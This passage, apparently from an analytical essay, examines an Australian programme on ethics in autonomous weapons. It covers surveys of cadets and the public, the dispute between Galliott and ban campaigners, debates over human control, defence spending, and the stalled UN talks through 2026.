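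Ipsos described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which is closer to the third robot than to the fourth. Of the cadets, 52 per cent were willing to deploy with the third robot, while 15 per cent of civilians supported the weapons Ipsos described. The share of cadets unwilling to deploy even with the fourth robot was smaller than the share of civilians who opposed those weapons. The comparison is rough, because a trainee officer may be willing to deploy with a weapon as part of the job while thinking that no country should have it. Even so, the results do not support the idea that cadets were as wary as the public.

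The wording of a poll can also change the result substantially. In an American experiment that Galliott and Wyatt cite, opposition fell from 48 to 27 per cent when the weapons were described as protecting US troops and working better than remotely operated ones. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a 2024 study in Japan in which people showed no significant preference for remote control over full autonomy. But Ipsos got a stable result when it kept the same question. Its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) again found 61 per cent opposed, this time across 28 countries.

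More recent work shows that the public distinguishes between military uses of AI. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, not including Australia, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The survey described the system as defensive, which probably raised its ratings. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions rated this use lower, but that objection hardly affected views of military AI overall, which depended far more on how useful people thought AI was in general.

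Information about risk also affects public support for autonomous weapons. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues varied what people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China read about targeting risks. Support shifted in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

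Soldiers have had less attention. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, many just after field exercises. Some said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, and others would let AI identify, target and engage. Like the cadets, they cared about accuracy and wanted explanations from the machine. They could answer partly in their own words, and they also asked for emergency stops, the feature missing from the Australian list. The researchers concluded that future surveys should follow hands-on use of a particular system, because abstract questions lead to speculation. That applies even more to cadets who had yet to lead a unit.

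### From attitudes to design rules

The cadet survey is decent evidence of what trainee officers at one academy thought in 2019, before the full-scale war in Ukraine made armed drones familiar, but it does not show that they were right. Galliott and Wyatt clearly disagreed with some of the answers, since they recommended ethics training to address those on enemy combatants and "acclimatization" training to address reluctance to serve with robots. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with value sensitive design, because designers should respond to reluctance that reflects users' values. Training is the right response only if the reluctance is a misunderstanding. Galliott and Wyatt had a case for correcting cadets who balked at robots much like equipment already in service, but these were only a few per cent of respondents. A survey cannot settle which of the other answers designers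 should build in and which trainers should try to change, because that is a moral question.

Three-quarters of the cadets considered loss of human control an important risk, but engineers who share that concern could still build very different weapons. They could require approval for every shot, give a supervisor a veto, or confine the weapon to a set area, as in the third scenario.

With funding from the research centre, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow this gap in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*. In 2023 they asked 1,980 Australians to allocate a limited budget to improving two autonomous systems, a minesweeping submarine and a drone that drops bombs. Before the exercise, they asked participants directly whether they supported developing technology that can detect and strike a target. Fifty-four per cent supported it, 25 per cent opposed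 it unless it outperformed humans, and 8 per cent opposed it even if it did.

For the drone, 28 per cent bought human-assisted decision-making, while 40 per cent bought video recordings of the bombings. The seven options averaged just under 28 per cent, so human assistance was about as popular as a typical feature, and its figure does not necessarily show indifference to human control. The drone had a stated accuracy of 98 per cent, and a less reliable one might have produced different choices. Context also mattered, as 23 per cent of those who left the submarine fully autonomous still paid for human help with the drone's decisions.

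The researchers had included video recording mainly to represent accountability, but many buyers wrote that they wanted it to check what the drone had hit or to improve its performance. Those purposes call for different designs, because footage for a war-crimes inquiry has to be secure and available to outsiders, while footage for engineers can stay with the manufacturer. The researchers concluded that translating values into design choices "is not straightforward".

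Some of the soldiers in Mezzacappa and colleagues' study wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 per cent for friendly forces and civilians. When smaller groups of soldiers said how confident the AI should be before they acted on its advice, the average was 70 to 80 per cent. These figures don't settle how reliable the AI must be, because accuracy and confidence are different measures, and software can report high confidence and be wrong. An engineer would have to test how often the system is right when it reports 75 per cent confidence, and someone would have to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable.

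## The "ethical killer robots" dispute

Many of the campaigners who want autonomous weapons banned would find them unacceptable however low their error rate. They had been arguing with Galliott for several years when the universities announced the programme in March 2019. The announcement brought the dispute into the news, along with some confusion about what the researchers planned to build.

### How the press described the programme

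The University of Queensland said the programme aimed to "embed ethics and the law" into autonomous defence systems. ABC News wrote of "ethical killing machines", and newspapers described robots with a sense of morality. Computerworld used the universities' phrase "embed ethics" in its headline but applied it to "autonomous weapons".

The press was right that the work concerned weapons, as Galliott's tank example and his group's leaflet show. "Killer robot" was the campaigners' term, but it also appears in the titles of Galliott's articles.

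The talk of moral machines was exaggerated. Surveys, advice to engineers and software that recognises ambulances do not require a machine with a sense of morality. Neither does MinAI, which only has to recognise what it must not attack. When Galliott spoke to Computerworld about a "sense of ethics", he was referring to the programmers' ethics.

The universities' wording was partly to blame, because "embed ethics" suggests that engineers can install values in a machine. In the same announcement, Liivoja described the more modest aim of clarifying the legal and ethical constraints on these systems. Deane-Peter Baker, the UNSW ethicist, later rejected the phrase "ethical" autonomous weapons. He argued in Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban* that the commander or operator decides what is ethical, and that the question is whether the weapon can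 carry out that decision.

### Galliott's change of sides

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition formed in 2012 to win a treaty against autonomous weapons. It had about 160 member organisations in 2020 and more than 240 by 2025. Its members include the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which the roboticist Noel Sharkey co-founded. SafeGround runs the campaign's Australian branch.

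Galliott once supported both groups. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015), he recalled being one of hundreds of early supporters and explained why he had changed his mind. Computerworld reported that he had signed an open letter calling for a ban. This was probably an earlier, smaller appeal, because he can hardly have signed the famous letter of 28 July 2015 and then attacked it in print two days later.

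Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW who helped publish the July letter, replied to Galliott point by point in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, an article in The Conversation.

Galliott's main argument was that no robot can really kill without human intervention, because people program it, build it and decide to use it. Walsh called this false and cited the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry robot on the border between the two Koreas, which he said had an automatic mode that could identify and kill people up to four kilometres away. Galliott's idea of intervention included everyone who had helped bring the attack about, while Walsh's included only people involved in the decision to fire.

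Galliott also pointed out that navies already use such weapons. Australian warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, and hardly anyone objects, because few civilians are nearby. Walsh replied that the letter covered only offensive weapons. Galliott's example shows that autonomy can be acceptable in the right place and against the right target, which supports strict limits as much as it supports having no ban.

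His claim that the signatories were actually afraid of sentient robots was weaker. Walsh replied that the letter did not discuss sentience.

They also disagreed about whether bans work. Galliott thought UN bans were "virtually useless" because the worst offenders ignore them. Walsh replied that countries had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since the treaty banning them, and that no army was using blinding lasers, which the UN had also banned. Walsh is right that a ban can reduce harm even if some countries ignore it. But a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to win and keep, because armed drones are now central to how militaries fight, which blinding lasers never were.

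Walsh's main complaint was that Galliott never explained where an arms race in these weapons would end. Galliott did not answer it in his comments to Computerworld four years later.

### Whether anyone can program ethics

Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told Computerworld that the campaign was "shocked" by the programme. She called the research "doomed", citing a widespread view among AI experts that nobody could ever program ethics and the laws of war into machines.

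This objection is stronger for some rules than for others. Engineers can write a rule against attacking a marked ambulance, even if the detector sometimes fails. Caldwell (2020), in *Australia Out of the Loop*, a report for SafeGround, described a harder case, in which a child picks up a gun in a war zone. A machine that treats anyone with a gun as a combatant would attack the child, while a soldier might hold back. But designers could train software to recognise children, so the case does not prove a permanent limit.

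Proportionality is a better example for the campaigners because, as Caldwell argued, the military value of an attack depends on the wider situation. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* records a stronger claim that the Australian Human Rights Commission made in evidence to a parliamentary subcommittee. The Commission argued that AI cannot weigh lives at all, however much it improves, because it cannot understand their intrinsic value. This claim is about what counts as judgement, so no test could refute it, and it does not show that a machine's decisions would harm more civilians than a soldier's.

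Galliott accepted much of the campaigners' premise. In an opinion piece republished by UNSW about the 2016 UN talks, he wrote that machines would always lack consciousness and "genuine human-level decision-making capability". He concluded that people would always be in control, while the campaigners concluded that machines should never choose whom to kill. Wareham's "doomed" criticism is a serious objection to a system like MaxAI, which would have to settle moral conflicts itself, but a much weaker one to the work the programme had planned.

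### Money, terrorists and the prospects for a ban

Walsh told Computerworld that he was "severely disappointed" in his university for spending so much on this part of the problem. He had earlier led 122 AI experts in asking the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, to take a firm stand against weapons that remove meaningful human control, a standard that has no agreed definition. He feared that these weapons would reach the black market once countries built them, and that terrorists would then have machines that would follow orders to kill every child or every member of an ethnic group.

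Galliott replied that a ban was "never going to occur" and that working directly with designers would produce a better humanitarian outcome. He dismissed the backlash as coming from a few "absolute pacifist peaceniks". That was a poor description of Walsh, who had written that he had nothing against defensive weapons.

Working with designers might well make Australian weapons safer, but it does not address terrorism, because anyone who steals or copies a weapon can try to remove its safeguards. A treaty would not bind terrorists either. Walsh hopes that if armies stop buying such weapons, there will be fewer to steal. Stopping these purchases works better for advanced missiles than for armed quadcopters, whose technology Walsh described in 2015 as practically on the shelves of hardware stores.

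Caldwell argued that Australia could support a ban while it studied the ethics of other military uses of AI, so it did not have to choose between the research and a treaty. There was still no ban in late 2026, which is consistent with Galliott's prediction. But states that refuse to back a treaty because they expect it to fail help make that prediction come true.

### Australia's refusal and human dignity

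Caldwell called the programme the research centre's "most worrying initiative". SafeGround believed Defence was using the programme to show that it took ethics seriously and to support its claim that a ban was premature.

The programme cannot have been the reason Australia called a sweeping ban premature, because Australia did so at the UN in November 2017, more than a year before the programme was announced. Officials could still have used the programme to defend that position, but Caldwell quotes none who did. The Australian statements in the SafeGround report rely on existing law and weapons reviews.

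SafeGround's moral objection would still apply even if the engineering succeeded. Caldwell argued that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity, even if the machine judges well. Defenders of this argument have to explain why such a death is worse than one from an artillery shell fired at a map reference, when the gunner never sees the victim either. Their best answer is probably that, with the shell, a person decided to attack that place at that time.

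Liivoja suggested that autonomous systems might sometimes be more reliable than people and so save lives. If that is true, anyone who still rejected them on grounds of dignity would be accepting extra deaths for the sake of the principle. Some people would accept that, and no experiment can show that they are wrong.

Caldwell added a more practical worry, that governments will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. That is a real drawback, but remotely piloted drones have it too.

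SafeGround was open to some military software with an ethical purpose. Caldwell wrote that systems that assist human decisions could be a "positive advancement", citing another of the research centre's projects, which aimed to advise drone operators on the law and ethics of a strike. Some of the campaigners might therefore accept a MinAI weapon if a person had chosen its target, though the campaigners would still object if a machine chose it.

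### How distant the human can be

Galliott responded to fears about control by saying there would "always be a human somewhere in the loop". He also told Computerworld that when robots operate autonomously or semi-autonomously, the person involved is "going to be very distant from any effect". The two remarks are compatible only because he used "in the loop" loosely.

In the usual sense, a person in the loop has to approve each attack, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. The Australian Army has used a similar scale, which the research organisation RAND Australia described to the Parliament of Australia subcommittee. The scale ends with the "autonomous" system, which a person starts and which then acts independently. Galliott's phrase covers that system too. In the UNSW piece he wrote that people stay in meaningful control "even if they are not present at the moment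 lethal action is executed", which could also be said of a soldier who lays a landmine and walks away.

Official statements have been similarly vague. In 2017 the foreign minister, Julie Bishop, promised only that there would always be "human interaction" with autonomous systems. Two years later, the chief of the defence force told senators there was no single answer to where the human belongs in the system.

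A commander can sometimes keep control of a weapon at a distance. If a drone searches a 20-kilometre square for artillery for two hours, the commander may know that the area is clear at launch but cannot know that a bus will arrive 90 minutes later. The commander can be far more confident about what the drone will hit if it searches one square kilometre of open sea for ten minutes. Galliott's naval guns are acceptable for much the same reason.

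The campaigners accept part of this. SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) proposes prohibiting weapons when nobody can limit where and for how long they operate, and regulating many others, which implies that such limits contribute to human control. It would also prohibit any autonomous weapon that targets people, however small the area it operates in. The two sides still disagree, but less than the argument over keeping a human in the loop suggests.

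Requiring approval for every shot also has problems. Baker told Powell that approval needs a reliable communications link, and that an army with such a link might as well use a remotely piloted weapon. He also said that nobody really knows whether a human in the loop improves the outcome, because people tend to trust the machine. In the shooting experiments, however, many cadets stopped trusting it.

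Galliott also claimed that the human would remain the "ultimate moral and legal arbiter". However, Liivoja told the Parliament of Australia subcommittee that when a system acts with some autonomy, possibly no individual has the intent required for a criminal conviction. A person could therefore be in the loop, as Galliott described, but too distant from the system's actions to be criminally guilty. The state that used the weapon would still be responsible, so victims might have a claim against its government even if no one could be convicted.

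### The public relations charge

Caldwell said Defence's ethics initiatives were "hollow" as long as it refused to rule out fully autonomous weapons. The VDST group's advertising gives this some support. UNSW listed the group's experience in managing media coverage and its expertise in influencing regulation, including "United Nations regulatory efforts". A team that offers both to examine a weapon's ethics and to improve its media coverage has a reason to play down bad news.

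The group's sales pitch is weak evidence of what it achieved, because the group named no story it had managed and no rule it had changed. Its largest study also drew publicity that Defence is very unlikely to have wanted, for the claim that most cadets were unwilling to serve with the most autonomous robots.

That study may have helped end the group's part in the programme. The Canberra Times' *Killer robots spark row between uni, defence over academic freedom* reported that the research centre and UNSW terminated their contract on 12 February 2021, with three years left. One person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the termination followed a formal complaint about attempts to limit academic freedom. The cadet survey was reportedly one source of friction, though the newspaper gave its sample as 8,000 instead of just over 800.

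The cause is uncertain. UNSW and Defence both described the decision as mutual, the researchers declined to comment, and The Canberra Times also heard of personality clashes. If the complaint was as described, the researchers were resisting control by their funder, which suggests they were not running a publicity exercise. It would also show that this kind of research is vulnerable to interference when the customer funds it.

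Because of the termination, UNSW's contract, worth about A$4 million, lasted only about two years. The University of Queensland, however, still lists Galliott as a member of a programme that ran until June 2024.

### Defence policy and spending

Australia now spends far more on autonomous systems than it did in 2019. Powell reported in 2026 that the country would invest A$1.7 billion in Ghost Shark, an underwater drone, and more than A$2 billion in Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft. Together, these projects will cost about 400 times the 2019 programme's budget. Both systems can carry out strikes, and a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with a missile in a trial in late 2025, but this does not mean that either chooses its own targets.

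According to Stanley, the government has also set aside A$3.4 billion over ten years for the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, a defence innovation scheme launched in 2023. Autonomy is only one of its priorities. Powell confirmed that the research centre which funded the ethics programme has closed.

Written policy has moved more slowly. Devitt and Copeland noted that Defence had not adopted a framework for governing AI, and that its best-known publication on the subject, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, was a technical report. Defence later told the Parliament of Australia subcommittee that it was developing its own policy on responsible AI. In the meantime, it relied on legal reviews and a "system of controls", the layers of rules and procedures that apply to all its technology. It promised not to deploy any weapon it could not use lawfully.

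That promise leaves open how much control a person must have. In 2025 SafeGround was still complaining that no Australian policy required meaningful human control, and Powell said the country was still refining its position on the ethics of these weapons.

Liivoja's research group at Queensland, which did the programme's legal work, told the subcommittee that Defence's AI policy had been "confused and convoluted". Liivoja nevertheless agreed with the government that existing law was a sufficient foundation. The subcommittee agreed, and also held that states remain responsible when no individual is. This is the nearest thing to a link between the programme and policy, but it is weak because Parliament of Australia does not mention the programme in its account of this evidence, and the government had reached its view of the law years earlier.

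### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Australia has opposed a new binding treaty throughout, though its tone has softened. The campaigner Matilda Byrne wrote in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons* that Australia had been more constructive in 2023. It endorsed measures on the design and use of these weapons, provided nobody treated them as legal requirements. That year it also told the UN General Assembly that "the time is not yet ripe" to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Powell found that Australia still opposed one in 2026, alongside Russia and the United States.

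By contrast, in September 2025 Brazil spoke on behalf of 42 countries in calling the experts' draft text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries supported that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The convention's 128 members met in Geneva in November 2026 but reached only a "minimal consensus" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia and the United States weakened the text over the week. In the early hours of the last day, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members settled on a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without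 deciding whether it would be binding.

Løvold does not mention Australia, and it is unclear whether Australia backed the majority's proposal. Løvold expects countries that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention, where no single state could veto the result, as they did with landmines. According to SafeGround, Australia has insisted that the convention is the only place for these talks. It may soon have to either drop that position or stay out while others write the rules.
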